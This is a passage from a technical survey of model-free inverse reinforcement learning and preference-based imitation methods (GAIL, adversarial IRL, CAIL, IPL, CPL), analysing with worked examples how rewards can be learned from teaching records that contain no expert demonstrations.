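It is still only a conjecture that an observer who can estimate a learner's rewards can also identify the best action for her, but the result for rewards already covers much of the simplest case, a task with one decision. If every estimated reward in such a task is within e of the truth, the action with the highest estimated reward is at most 2e worse than the best one. The conjectures would add error bounds that don't depend on how rarely she takes each action or how long she needs to try them all.

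Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that people may not fit the Boltzmann model, because to fit it they would have to learn the value of every option perfectly. They also point out that knowing only the best action may not be enough. If the environment changes, as when a chair blocked the way from the aisle to the table, the observer has to know which of the remaining actions is better.

### Whose aim does the learning reveal?

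Jacq, Ramponi, Sivakumar and their colleagues all observed programs learning from the true reward, like the agents whose successive checkpoints T-REX ranked by time. As these programs improved, they therefore got better at the true task. In a teaching record, the person and the robot may both be learning, but from different rewards.

A person who is still learning the task reveals her own aim as she improves. If the user who spilled 75% of her coffee later spills 60% and then 45%, the trend suggests that she wants to keep the cup upright, even if the robot does not know how well she could have done. The robot has to assume that she is improving and that her aim stays the same, because no single reward would explain the whole sequence if her aim changed as she learned.

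A robot trained on the teacher's feedback learns from a reward model, which is the program's estimate of what she wants. Someone watching the robot learn can infer that model, including any errors, but can infer the teacher's aim only to the extent that the model is right. In the earlier example, the teacher's one comparison between the table and the sink is right 90% of the time. A perfect observer could work out which place the robot is rewarded for, but that place would be the wrong one 10% of the time.

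More data about the robot can make this error worse. Someone who watched an agent train on T-REX's Pong reward, which favoured long games, would become more and more sure that long games were the aim, and might conclude that the people who ranked the original attempts wanted them.

A robot's reward model may also change as new comparisons arrive during the session. If it assigns more reward to the sink after the first round and to the table after the second, a regression over both rounds would mix two rewards. Fitting each round separately would show roughly how the reward model changed. This could help someone who has the robot's logs but not the comparisons, or who wants to check what the robot learned from the feedback.

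Sometimes the person's judgement determines whether one policy replaces another. In slides for their paper, Jacq and colleagues mention people who have built increasingly good policies. If an engineer keeps a new version of a robot's policy only when she thinks it is better than the old one, the sequence of versions she keeps is an implicit ranking that directly reveals her preferences.

When a teacher takes over from a robot, the same trajectory can reflect both her learning and the robot's. An observer who wants to learn from the teacher's progress has to separate her moves from the robot's, then compare her early and late corrections in similar states. This comparison is harder because the robot gets stuck in different places as it learns. A session with a dozen takeovers may contain few situations that she faced twice, whereas Jacq and colleagues' observer had 1,000 moves from each policy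 in a small grid world.

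## Model-free inverse reinforcement learning when the expert set contains no expert

An observer who infers a reward from a learner's progress needs to know how that person or program learns. The best-known model-free IRL algorithms ignore progress and look for a reward that favours an expert set over other trajectories. A teaching record may contain no expert demonstrations, so the outcome depends on whether its trajectories are placed in the expert set or in the set it is compared with.

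Maximum entropy IRL compares each demonstration with alternative trajectories. A model-free method samples these alternatives, usually from the robot's own unskilled attempts, so non-expert trajectories already serve as one side of the comparison.

### Four methods and their contrast samples

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline policy that produces trajectory τ with probability Q(τ). They look for the distribution closest to Q whose average features match the demonstrations, within a small tolerance. "Closest" means having the smallest relative entropy, which is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is

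P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z,

where f(τ) lists the discounted feature totals of the trajectory and θ contains the reward weights.

Adjusting the weights requires the average features under P, which the learner estimates from sampled trajectories. It can sample with any policy whose action probabilities are known, as long as that policy has some chance of taking every action the baseline might take. Each sample is weighted in proportion to exp(θ·f(τ)) × U(τ)/π(τ), where U(τ) is the probability that the baseline policy picks the actions in τ and π(τ) is the probability that the sampling policy does. If the sampling policy is twice as likely as the baseline to pick those actions, the sample counts half as much as it would if the two were equally likely to pick them. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel, so the method needs no model of the environment.

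In a 50 × 50 grid world, Boularias and colleagues' model-free method learned a reward similar to the expert's from ten expert demonstrations and ten trajectories from a random policy. A model-based method that estimated the transitions from samples never learned that the goal was valuable. Boularias and colleagues also note that the demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal. But they guarantee only that the learner's return will be close to the demonstrator's, so a learner that copies a bad demonstrator still satisfies the guarantee.

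*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) replaced the hand-written features with a neural network and estimated Z from "background samples". In the cup task, a random robot takes each of the six routes with probability 1/6, so each attempt contributes exp(G) divided by 1/6, or 6 exp(G). The average of these contributions approaches 12.84, the value of Z that the backward recursion gave. Samples from a robot that favours the desk would lead to the same value, because each contribution is divided by the probability of the route taken. The background samples therefore show the learner which attempts are possible but not which ones the teacher wants.

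Random sampling is inefficient in a large task because almost all the samples perform very badly. Guided cost learning improves the robot's policy as the reward changes, so that new samples come from the regions that contribute most to Z. It keeps all the samples from earlier policies. It also adds the demonstrations to the background samples, because the calculation often broke down without them.

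A real robot that learned from 25 to 30 human demonstrations placed a dish in a rack in every attempt and poured almonds into a cup in 85% of attempts. With relative entropy IRL, the success rates were 0% and 10%. When the researchers trained a new pouring policy on the finished reward, success fell to 34%, so the reward was reliable only near the attempts used to learn it. One part of the method also assumes that a demonstration makes steady progress towards its goal. If a failed attempt ended at the sink, this assumption would push the learner to treat the sink as the goal.

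Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, go straight to a policy. Their method, GAIL, repeats three steps:

1. The robot makes some attempts with its current policy.
2. A classifier learns to distinguish the state-action pairs in these attempts from those in the expert set.
3. The robot changes its policy so that the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's more often.

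*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL) proves that this process minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between the robot's occupancy measure and that of the expert set. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) therefore classifies GAIL and its successors as "distribution matching".

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same loop but structure the classifier so that they can extract a reward from it. To help when the environment changes, they can also make that reward depend only on the state and use a separate term to absorb potential shaping. They learned a reward from a four-legged robot running forwards, then disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the learned reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for the old GAIL policy.

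| Method | Role of the expert set | Role of the non-expert trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy IRL | sets the average features to match | estimate the average features under the current reward |
| Guided cost learning | gets a high reward, and joins the background samples | estimate Z |
| GAIL | examples of "expert" for the classifier | examples of "not expert" |
| Adversarial IRL | examples of "expert" for the classifier | examples of "not expert" |

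All four methods can use bad trajectories as contrast samples. None of them checks whether the trajectories in the expert set are good.

### What the classifier learns

Let p(τ) be the probability of a trajectory in the expert set and q(τ) its probability among the contrast samples. D(τ) is the probability the classifier gives to "expert". If it sees equal numbers of both kinds, trajectory τ contributes to its loss

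−p(τ) ln D(τ) − q(τ) ln(1 − D(τ)).

The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to D(τ) is zero, which means p(τ)/D(τ) = q(τ)/(1 − D(τ)). The best classifier is therefore

D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)).

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, observe that the learner already knows q, because q comes from its own policy. They build q into the classifier and leave only the reward to learn:

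D(τ) = (exp(r(τ))/Z) / (exp(r(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

This equals the best classifier exactly when exp(r(τ))/Z = p(τ), or

r(τ) = ln p(τ) + ln Z.

The learned reward of a trajectory is the logarithm of its probability in the expert set, plus a constant. The contrast samples help the learner find this reward, but with enough data and a flexible enough network they don't affect the result.

Fu and colleagues derive the same result for single actions. Their classifier's reward for an action is ln π(a | s), where π is the policy that produced the expert set. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is exactly Boltzmann-rational, with β = 1, for the reward derived from it, because exponentiating that reward gives back the policy. The model therefore fits a bad demonstrator as well as a good one, so checking the fit won't reveal that the expert set is bad.

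GAIL's classifier doesn't have this form. Once the robot matches the expert set, p and q are equal, so D is 0.5 everywhere. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can extract a reward from such a classifier. For this reason, Osa and colleagues don't fully count GAIL as IRL.

### A record in which the wanted behaviour is rare

Suppose a teacher wants behaviour A, and the robot makes 100 attempts during her lessons. Each attempt is a single choice between A, B and C. The robot does A 20 times, B 50 times and C 30 times, and someone puts the whole record into the expert set. With β = 1, the learned rewards are as follows, leaving out the constant:

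| Behaviour | Share of the record | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (wanted) | 0.2 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 |
| B | 0.5 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |
| C | 0.3 | ln 0.3 = −1.20 |

The wanted behaviour gets the lowest reward. A robot that maximises this reward always does B, so it does what the teacher wants even less often than the robot in the record did. A robot trained with GAIL reproduces the record and does A in 20% of its attempts.

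A different β would stretch or shrink the gaps between the rewards but not change their order. A thousand attempts in the same proportions would give the same rewards with more precision.

Any algorithm that uses only the counts has this problem. A teacher who wanted B could have left a record with the same counts, for instance if her robot learned slowly. The algorithm must return the same answer for both teachers, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Doing better requires more information about how the record was produced.

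### Using only the last attempts

One such fact is that the teaching worked. Suppose the robot started to do what the teacher wanted near the end of the session:

| Part of the record | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 82 attempts | 4 | 49 | 29 |
| Last 18 attempts | 16 | 1 | 1 |

If only the last 18 attempts go into the expert set, A gets a reward ln 16 = 2.77 points higher than B or C, and the robot learns the right behaviour. But choosing those attempts requires knowing that the teaching succeeded, and roughly when, and the counts alone show only that the robot's behaviour changed.

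The expert set now consists of the trained robot's behaviour, including its mistakes. Suppose A means putting the cup on the table, and in nine attempts out of ten the trained robot leaves it right at the edge. Adversarial IRL then gives the edge 2.2 points (ln 9) more reward than the middle of the table. This preference for the edge comes from the robot's habit, and the teacher may never have noticed where on the table the cup was.

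The main experiments on adversarial methods used expert sets of this kind. Ho and Ermon and Fu and colleagues made their demonstrations by training an agent on the true reward and recording what it did. The scores in the second paper show how closely the learners copied it:

| Task | Agent that supplied the demonstrations | GAIL | Adversarial IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,538 | 1,359 | 1,239 |
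| HalfCheetah | 1,811 | 1,643 | 1,840 |
| Swimmer | 141 | 140 | 139 |

These results are good evidence that model-free IRL can learn from the final trajectories of trained agents. But those agents had learned from the true reward, whereas a taught robot learns from a reward model that may be wrong. If the program still has that model, it can train a new robot on it directly, and IRL on the taught robot's behaviour would at best recover the same model.

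### Relying on a majority of experts

The learner could also assume that most of the data are good, as methods that tolerate bad demonstrations without labels often do. If more than half the attempts show the wanted behaviour, no other behaviour can be as common, so the learner can find it by counting.

No behaviour qualifies in the example, because B makes up exactly half the record. One more attempt at B would give it 51 out of 101, and a method that relies on the majority would then choose B with confidence. If the robot continued as in its last 18 attempts, A would draw level with B after 36 more attempts, with 52 each, and would make up more than half of the record only after 78.

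A session can therefore succeed and still leave a record that fails the majority test. This is likely when the teacher stops as soon as the robot gets it right, since most attempts then come before its first success. More bad attempts make the problem worse, as in the earlier example where 22 bad demonstrators outweighed a careful one.

Tasks with many steps are harder still, because the reward depends on how often the robot took each action in each state. Even if most complete attempts are good, the few visits to a dangerous state may all come from bad ones. For example, if skilled attempts never cross the desk, the learner sees what the robot does above the laptop only in attempts that had already gone wrong.

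### Comparing the record with the untaught robot

Relative entropy IRL offers a way to use a record in which the wanted behaviour is rare. Its sampling policy has no effect on the final answer, but its baseline policy does. If each behaviour has its own feature and the tolerance is negligible, the formula for P gives behaviour i the reward

θᵢ = ln(pᵢ / Qᵢ) + constant,

where pᵢ is its share of the expert set and Qᵢ its share under the baseline. With a baseline that chooses at random, this is the log-frequency again. But suppose the baseline is the untaught robot, as represented by the first 82 attempts:

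| Behaviour | Share of the whole record | Share of the first 82 attempts | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.41 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.16 |

A now ranks first, even though it is still the rarest behaviour in the record, because the reward measures which behaviours became more common after the lessons took effect. Like other ways of learning from progress, this simple one can go wrong if the robot changed for a reason unrelated to the lessons, such as a worn joint that made B difficult.

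Rare events can also distort the ranking. If the robot tried a fourth behaviour once at the end and never before, that behaviour's ratio would be infinite and it would rank above A. Boularias and colleagues allow some tolerance in matching the features, which can prevent a single stray attempt from having this effect, but matching the shares exactly does not prevent it.

This use of the baseline follows from Boularias and colleagues' formula, but they did not test their method on teaching records. It also requires the log to include the untaught robot's policy, or enough early attempts to estimate it. Standard adversarial IRL can't make the same comparison, because it builds the contrast distribution into the classifier so that the distribution cancels. A plain classifier trained once to distinguish the record from the early attempts could make the comparison, since D/(1 − D) equals p/q.

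### An expert at a different task

B and C may be failures for this teacher and still be excellent ways of doing something else. Hindsight relabelling makes use of this. The program takes an attempt that failed at one task and stores it as an example of a task at which it succeeded. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, show that choosing the new label is itself an IRL problem. Given a list of tasks with known rewards, the probability that an attempt belongs to a task is

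P(task | τ) ∝ P(task) exp(G(τ)) / Z,

where G(τ) and Z both come from that task's reward.

Suppose the robot carries the cup through the aisle to the sink. This route has a probability of 0.575 if the task is to reach the sink and 0.078 if it is to reach the table. If the two tasks are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the attempt belongs to the sink task is 0.88.

Dividing by Z corrects for tasks in which high returns are easy to get. Suppose a third task gives 3 points for every attempt, wherever the cup ends up. The trip to the sink earns 3 points under this reward and only 2 under the sink reward, so a program that compared only the returns would assign every attempt to the easy task. But all six routes earn 3 points under the easy task, so each has a probability of only 1/6. If the three tasks are equally likely beforehand, the trip to the sink gives the sink task a probability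 of 0.70 and the easy task 0.20.

A robot moving at random that happened to end up at the sink would get the same labels, although its path carries no information about what the teacher wants. The formula finds the task for which an attempt would be a good demonstration. It accounts for whether anyone wants that task done only through P(task), which has to come from somewhere else.

Relabelling can still make a poor teaching record useful. The robot can learn to do A from the 20 attempts at A, B from the 50 and C from the 30. The teacher then only has to say which task she wants. If all three are equally likely, her answer carries 1.58 bits of information, and she could give it with two error-free comparisons. None of the 100 attempts has to be an expert demonstration of her task, but the robot needs the list of tasks and their rewards, which an ordinary IRL learner doesn't have.

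### When unlabelled trajectories are enough

Trajectories without labels can show a model-free IRL algorithm which behaviour the teacher wants if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The wanted behaviour is the most common one in the expert set. In a task with several steps, the wanted action must be the most common one in every state the new robot will visit.
- Someone knows which part of the record contains successful behaviour, for instance because the teacher approved the final policy.
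- Someone knows how the robot behaved before the lessons, and the lessons increased the share of the wanted behaviour by a larger factor than that of any other.

The first condition is enough for a robot that only has to repeat the most common behaviour in the same environment. If the robot must weigh one reward against another, the sizes of the rewards also have to be right. For that, each behaviour's share of the expert set must follow the Boltzmann model with a known β, and a robot that is still learning seldom behaves that way. If A is worth 2 points more than B, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 does A 7.4 times as often as B. In the last 18 attempts, A occurs 16 times as often as B, which would make A look 2.8 points better.

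The algorithm cannot check any of the three conditions from the trajectories alone, but a teacher often can in a few seconds, by watching two attempts and saying which is better. Preference filtering uses these judgements to choose the expert set.

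## Model-free methods that put human judgements in the expert's place

A teacher can watch the robot's attempts and keep the ones she likes. An IRL algorithm treats these as expert demonstrations, even though no expert made them. The behaviour she wants then doesn't have to be the most common one at the start, and nobody has to know when the robot began to succeed.

### Keeping the preferred attempts

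Jing, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Task Transfer by Preference-Based Cost Learning*, built adversarial IRL around this kind of selection. They wanted to take a robot that can do one task and teach it a related one. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Adversarial IRL learns a policy and a cost (a negative reward) from the current expert set.
2. The policy generates new attempts.
3. A person keeps the attempts that suit the new task and discards the others.
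4. The kept attempts become the next expert set.

The method stops when the person discards almost nothing, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Jing and colleagues model the selection as rejection sampling, which turns samples from one probability distribution into samples from another. Suppose the current policy produces attempt τ with probability p(τ), and ideal behaviour on the new task would produce it with probability p\*(τ). The person keeps τ with probability

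p\*(τ) / (M p(τ)),

where M is a constant large enough that the result never exceeds 1. The kept attempts then follow the distribution p\*.

M is also the average number of attempts she has to watch for each one she keeps. If the robot should ideally do A 90% of the time but does it once in 1,000 attempts, M is at least 900. If the robot never does A, no finite M is large enough. The method therefore works only if the robot already has some chance of making every attempt she wants.

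A real teacher can't calculate these probabilities, but she can keep good attempts more often than bad ones. Take the record with 20 attempts at A, 50 at B and 30 at C, and suppose she keeps every A, a fifth of the Bs and a tenth of the Cs. This leaves 20, 10 and 3. If the policy reproduces these shares exactly and she applies the same standards to its next attempts, the shares change as follows:

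| Rounds of selection | A | B | C | Learned reward of A minus that of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% | −0.92 |
| 1 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 2.30 |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 0.1% | 3.91 |

A ranks first after one round, but the gap between the rewards grows by ln 5, about 1.61, with each further round. The learned reward therefore shows that A is better than B but not by how much.

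One round isn't always enough. If she kept half of the Bs, 25 of them would remain against 20 As, and B would still get the higher reward. More rounds would correct this, because she keeps A more often than anything else. The learner could also correct it in a single round by comparing the kept attempts with all the attempts. In the first example, A's share triples while B's falls to three fifths of what it was. The ratio of 3 to three fifths is 5, because she keeps A five times as often as B.

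If the record contained no A, selection would only make B more dominant, and A would never appear unless the policy tried something new. A rare behaviour can also disappear by chance. If the robot does A 1% of the time, a batch of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no A, and a policy that copied that batch exactly would never do A again.

Jing and colleagues reward the policy for varied behaviour, which helps it explore. They also randomly return some discarded attempts to the expert set and never discard more than half of a batch. These precautions slow the selection. Even a teacher who always keeps A could raise its share to only 40% in the first round and 80% in the second.

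### A selection rule that can go too far

Jing and colleagues prove that each selection improves the average attempt, as measured by the standard the person uses to select. That standard is the difference between an attempt's cost on the new task and its cost under the current policy's task. The difference should therefore change as the policy changes, and disappear once the policy has learned the new task. But their convergence argument uses the same difference in every round, and their description of the experiments does too.

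For example, suppose attempt X has a cost of 0 on both tasks, while attempt Y has a cost of 3 on the old task and 1 on the new one. An expert at the old task produces X about 20 times as often as Y. The rule keeps Y 7.4 times as often as X, which leaves X 2.7 times as common, exactly as their costs on the new task imply. A second round with the same rule would make Y 2.7 times as common as X, although X is better at the new task. A teacher who keeps better attempts more often would not cause this problem.

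Jing and colleagues compare their selection standard to the utility function in *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper by Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann. They argue that earlier preference-based methods mostly learned the utility behind each comparison and did not study the distribution of trajectories, which their own method needs to generate new attempts for selection.

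### What the selection experiments used

In the experiments, a computer program that knew the true costs made the selections in place of human teachers. Agents fully trained on the old task supplied the starting demonstrations, so the robot began with expert demonstrations of a related task instead of clumsy attempts.

In one test, the demonstrations showed a car climbing either of two hills, and the new task was to climb a particular one, so selection only had to remove half of the behaviour. In a harder test, the demonstrations showed a simulated arm reaching for either of two targets, and the new task was to reach the point midway between them, which none of the demonstrations did. In both tests, within four to six rounds, the method performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true cost.

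On two simulated walking robots, Jing and colleagues' method performed about as well as MAML, which needs the true cost of the new task, though their method could take more rounds on the harder robot. Across their tests, it needed fewer than ten rounds of fewer than 100 queries each, so fewer than 1,000 queries in total.

### Weighting attempts instead of discarding them

Discarding an attempt also discards whatever was good in it. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, keep all the data and give each state-action pair x a confidence score r(x), the probability that it came from an optimal policy. By Bayes' rule, the share of x in optimal behaviour is

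r(x) p(x) / α,

where p(x) is its share of the record and α is the average score. If A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.2 and 0.1, then α is 0.33 and A's weighted share is 0.2/0.33, or 61%. One round of selection gave the same result, but weighting removes the luck of which attempts the teacher happens to keep.

The scores have to be accurate probabilities. If a labeller gives B a score of 0.5, B again outweighs A, even though the labeller has ranked the two correctly.

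Wu and colleagues propose two methods that need scores for only part of the data. The first, 2IWIL, trains a classifier to estimate the missing scores and then runs GAIL on the weighted data. The second, IC-GAIL, leaves the record unchanged and mixes bad behaviour into the robot's side of the comparison. If A has a score of 1 and B and C have 0, the program adds the 80 attempts at B and C to the robot's side, and the robot can make the two sides match only by doing A.

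Wu and colleagues labelled 20% of the data in simulated robot tasks with scores. A third of the data came from an optimal policy and the rest from two partly trained ones. Both methods did much better than GAIL trained on all the data without weights, and IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy in four tasks. But the scores came from a pretrained classifier, not from people. Wu and colleagues suggest that ordinary basketball fans could score plays they can't make themselves. Fans could plausibly judge the quality of a play, but it's less plausible that they could give accurate probabilities.

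*Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had no confidence scores for its comparison of imitation methods, so it used each demonstrator's normalised true reward instead. The comparison also included WGAIL, which needs no labels because it estimates confidence from the classifier's output and the robot's action probabilities. In a task with a single decision, WGAIL's formula gives the most confidence to the most common behaviour, so it would favour B in the example.

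### Learning the weights from a few rankings

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, replace the scores with a ranking of a few trajectories. Their method, CAIL, learns the weights while it runs adversarial IRL:

1. The program tries out a learning step with the current weights.
2. It checks whether the resulting reward puts the ranked trajectories in the right order, and changes the weights to reduce the mistakes.
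3. It takes the real learning step with the new weights.

The ranking covered 5% of the trajectories, or 10 out of 200 in a task where a simulated arm reached for a target. CAIL clearly outperformed the next-best method on that task and on a real robot arm (p = 0.02). Its lead was not statistically significant on the simulated Ant (p = 0.14) or a simulated industrial arm (p = 0.10).

Those records included optimal or nearly optimal demonstrations. When the researchers removed all the optimal ones from the Ant data, leaving only attempts by partly trained agents, CAIL still did best, and this time its lead was significant (p = 0.007). This is direct evidence that adversarial IRL can learn from a record without optimal demonstrations if someone ranks a small part of it. However, the ranking came from the true reward, so the test does not show how well CAIL would work with a ranking that contained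 human mistakes.

CAIL can only weight moves that someone made, but because it weights each move separately, it can combine good parts of different attempts. Suppose two attempts pass through the same doorway. One takes the short way to the door and a detour afterwards, and the other does the reverse. If CAIL gives the short halves more weight, the robot learns a route with no detour, which neither attempt followed.

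### Adding comparisons to adversarial imitation

*Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (2023) uses comparisons directly in the adversarial loop. This is difficult because a comparison is a fixed judgement about two trajectories, while an ordinary GAIL classifier measures how the robot should change, so its output for the same trajectory shifts as the robot improves.

The method, AILP, solves this by removing the robot's current policy from the reward:

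r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) − φ(s, a).

Here π is the robot's policy, and φ is a network's estimate of ln π(a | s) minus the log-probability of the same action under the demonstrator's policy. If the estimate is exact, only the demonstrator's log-probability remains in the reward. The program adds a penalty whenever this reward gives the preferred trajectory a lower return than the other one. Without the ln π term, the comparisons worked poorly.

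The researchers tested AILP on six simulated tasks, such as pressing a button and closing a drawer. A program with access to the true reward answered the comparisons. For opening a window, they varied both kinds of feedback. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts:

| Comparisons per 5,000 steps | No demonstrations | One imperfect | Nine imperfect | Nine expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
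| 0 | 0 | 7 | 28 | 87 |
| 1 | 8 | 75 | 92 | 88 |
| 5 | 65 | 83 | 93 | 92 |
| 10 | 72 | 97 | 100 | 97 |
| 20 | 98 | 100 | 95 | 98 |

The imperfect demonstrations came from partly trained policies that could not, on average, finish the task. Without comparisons, nine imperfect demonstrations led to only 28% success. With one comparison per 5,000 steps, or one for every 20 attempts, they worked about as well as nine expert demonstrations. The same rate of comparisons achieved almost nothing without demonstrations, probably because the imperfect demonstrations brought the robot close enough to the window for a few comparisons to be informative.

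The first column shows that AILP can learn without demonstrations, but it needs many more judgements. At 20 comparisons per 5,000 steps, 800,000 steps of practice would require 3,200 comparisons. Before the first comparison, the robot practised visiting as many different states as possible, because the learner gains little from comparisons between purely random attempts.

Without demonstrations, AILP did about as well as PEBBLE, an established preference-learning method, across the six tasks. The adversarial part then has no expert set, so AILP becomes ordinary preference learning with an unusual reward formula.

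### Reading the reward out of a value function

Preference learning usually trains one network to predict rewards and then others to find good behaviour. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, remove the reward network. Their method, IPL, calculates an action's reward by subtracting the value of what follows from the value of the action:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)].

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state. In the cup task, moving from the counter over the desk has a value of 1, because the robot loses a point and can then earn 2 at the table. The value from the desk onwards is 2, so the reward for the move is 1 − 2 = −1.

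IPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts Q until the rewards fit the comparisons. It alternates these adjustments with updates to V, so that the values come to describe the best behaviour. It uses recorded transitions instead of a model of the environment.

Many Q-functions fit the same comparisons, because adding the same amount to the reward of every step changes Q but not the preferences between clips of equal length. Q can therefore grow without limit, so IPL penalises large implied rewards. Without this penalty, its score on a walking task fell from 60 to 5.

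Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on comparisons from real people. Two of the tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can, had recordings both from proficient operators and from a group of mixed ability. On the can task, IPL scored 75 with the proficient recordings and 58 with the mixed ones. An agent that knew the true reward dropped by about the same amount, from 75 to 56. The drop therefore seems to come mainly from the mixed recordings rather than from imperfect knowledge of the reward.

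### Learning a policy straight from comparisons

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) removes the value function as well. The usual model of how people compare clips adds up the rewards within each clip. If neither clip reaches the goal, both may score zero, even if one moves towards the goal and the other away from it. CPL instead assumes that people judge clips by regret, which is how far each move falls short of the best behaviour from that point.

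Like MILE, CPL uses an action's log-probability to measure how good it is compared with the alternatives. It therefore replaces the sum of rewards in the Bradley–Terry model with

Σ γᵗ α ln π(aₜ | sₜ),

where α sets how random the policy is. Training then consists of making the moves in preferred clips more probable than those in rejected clips. It requires no reward network, no value function and no further interaction with the environment.

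Suppose one clip shows the robot stepping from the counter into the aisle, and another shows it stepping from the aisle to the sink. Both moves have a reward of 0, so the usual model predicts that the teacher is equally likely to prefer either clip. With α = 1, the best policy takes the first move 73% of the time and the second 11% of the time. CPL therefore predicts that she prefers the first clip with probability 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.11) = 0.87.

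Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the teacher's optimal policy if she follows the regret model and supplies unlimited comparisons. With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, and some favour actions that never appear in the recorded behaviour. CPL therefore gives less weight to the rejected clip in each pair, which favours policies that stay close to that behaviour.

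The CPL experiments covered six simulated tasks, using recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. CPL beat copying the best recorded attempts, and on five of the tasks it beat a two-step method similar to T-REX when comparisons were sparse. But the simulated teacher's answers followed the regret model, which favours CPL.

Both papers also used the same human comparisons for two simulated walking robots. The "replay" recordings come from agents in training, up to about a third of expert performance, while the "expert" recordings also include data from the end of training. The replay sets had 500 comparisons and the expert sets 100. Higher scores are better:

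| Recordings | True reward | Reward network | IPL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 83 | 70 | 74 | 72 |
| Hopper, expert | 74 | 103 | 75 | 109 |
| Walker, replay | 73 | 69 | 60 | 48 |
| Walker, expert | 108 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The first three columns of scores come from Hejna and Sadigh and the last comes from the later paper. Small differences between the last column and the others mean little, because the two papers' scores for their own versions of the reward-network method differ by up to 14 points on the same data.

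The replay recordings most resemble a teaching record without experts. On these, the reward network, IPL and CPL all scored below the true reward, though fairly close to it on Hopper. Two larger reward models that Hejna and Sadigh also list each scored slightly above the true reward on one of the two robots. CPL did poorly on Walker, perhaps because the person who made the comparisons followed planned rules that don't fit the regret model. CPL also had extra help in this test from a separate model, which learned to predict the person's answers and labelled many more pairs with its predictions.

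Later work keeps the training method but changes its purpose or the source of the judgements. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL to learn safe behaviour from recorded data. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses a contrastive objective with comparisons from a model that can interpret images. Using a model's comparisons saves human effort, but the robot learns that model's preferences instead of the teacher's, as with PairRM.

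### Is this still inverse reinforcement learning?

Whether these methods count as IRL depends on whose behaviour the reward has to explain. Jing and colleagues run an IRL algorithm on the robot's selected trajectories, so their method is IRL in the usual sense. IPL and CPL explain the person's choices between trajectories, an approach most researchers call preference learning. Hejna and Sadigh note that both fields try to model the expert's reward and differ mainly in their data.

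CPL doesn't produce a separate reward, but Hejna and colleagues prove that its policy is always optimal for some reward. This guarantee would hold even for an untrained network because, as with adversarial IRL, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational for the reward ln π(a | s). The evidence that CPL has found the teacher's reward therefore has to come from how well the policy fits her comparisons.

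The name matters little if the robot only has to repeat the task in the same kitchen, but the robot needs a reward if the environment changes. Suppose CPL has learned the cup task perfectly and a chair then blocks the way from the aisle to the table. Under the old policy, the robot still steps into the aisle 73% of the time. But if it treats the policy's log-probabilities as rewards and learns again, it correctly finds that the desk route to the table is now 1 point better than leaving the cup on the shelf.

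This works only while each remaining action leads to the same place as before. If the floor becomes slippery and three quarters of the moves from the aisle to the table end at the shelf, the aisle route is worth 0.5 points on average and the desk route is worth 1. The aisle route still scores a point higher under the log-probabilities, because they score the attempted move to the table even when the cup ends up on the shelf. IPL's rewards and the costs that Jing and colleagues learn have the same fault, since both score actions instead of outcomes. The version of adversarial IRL that scores only states can avoid this fault if the teacher's selections have given it the right expert set.
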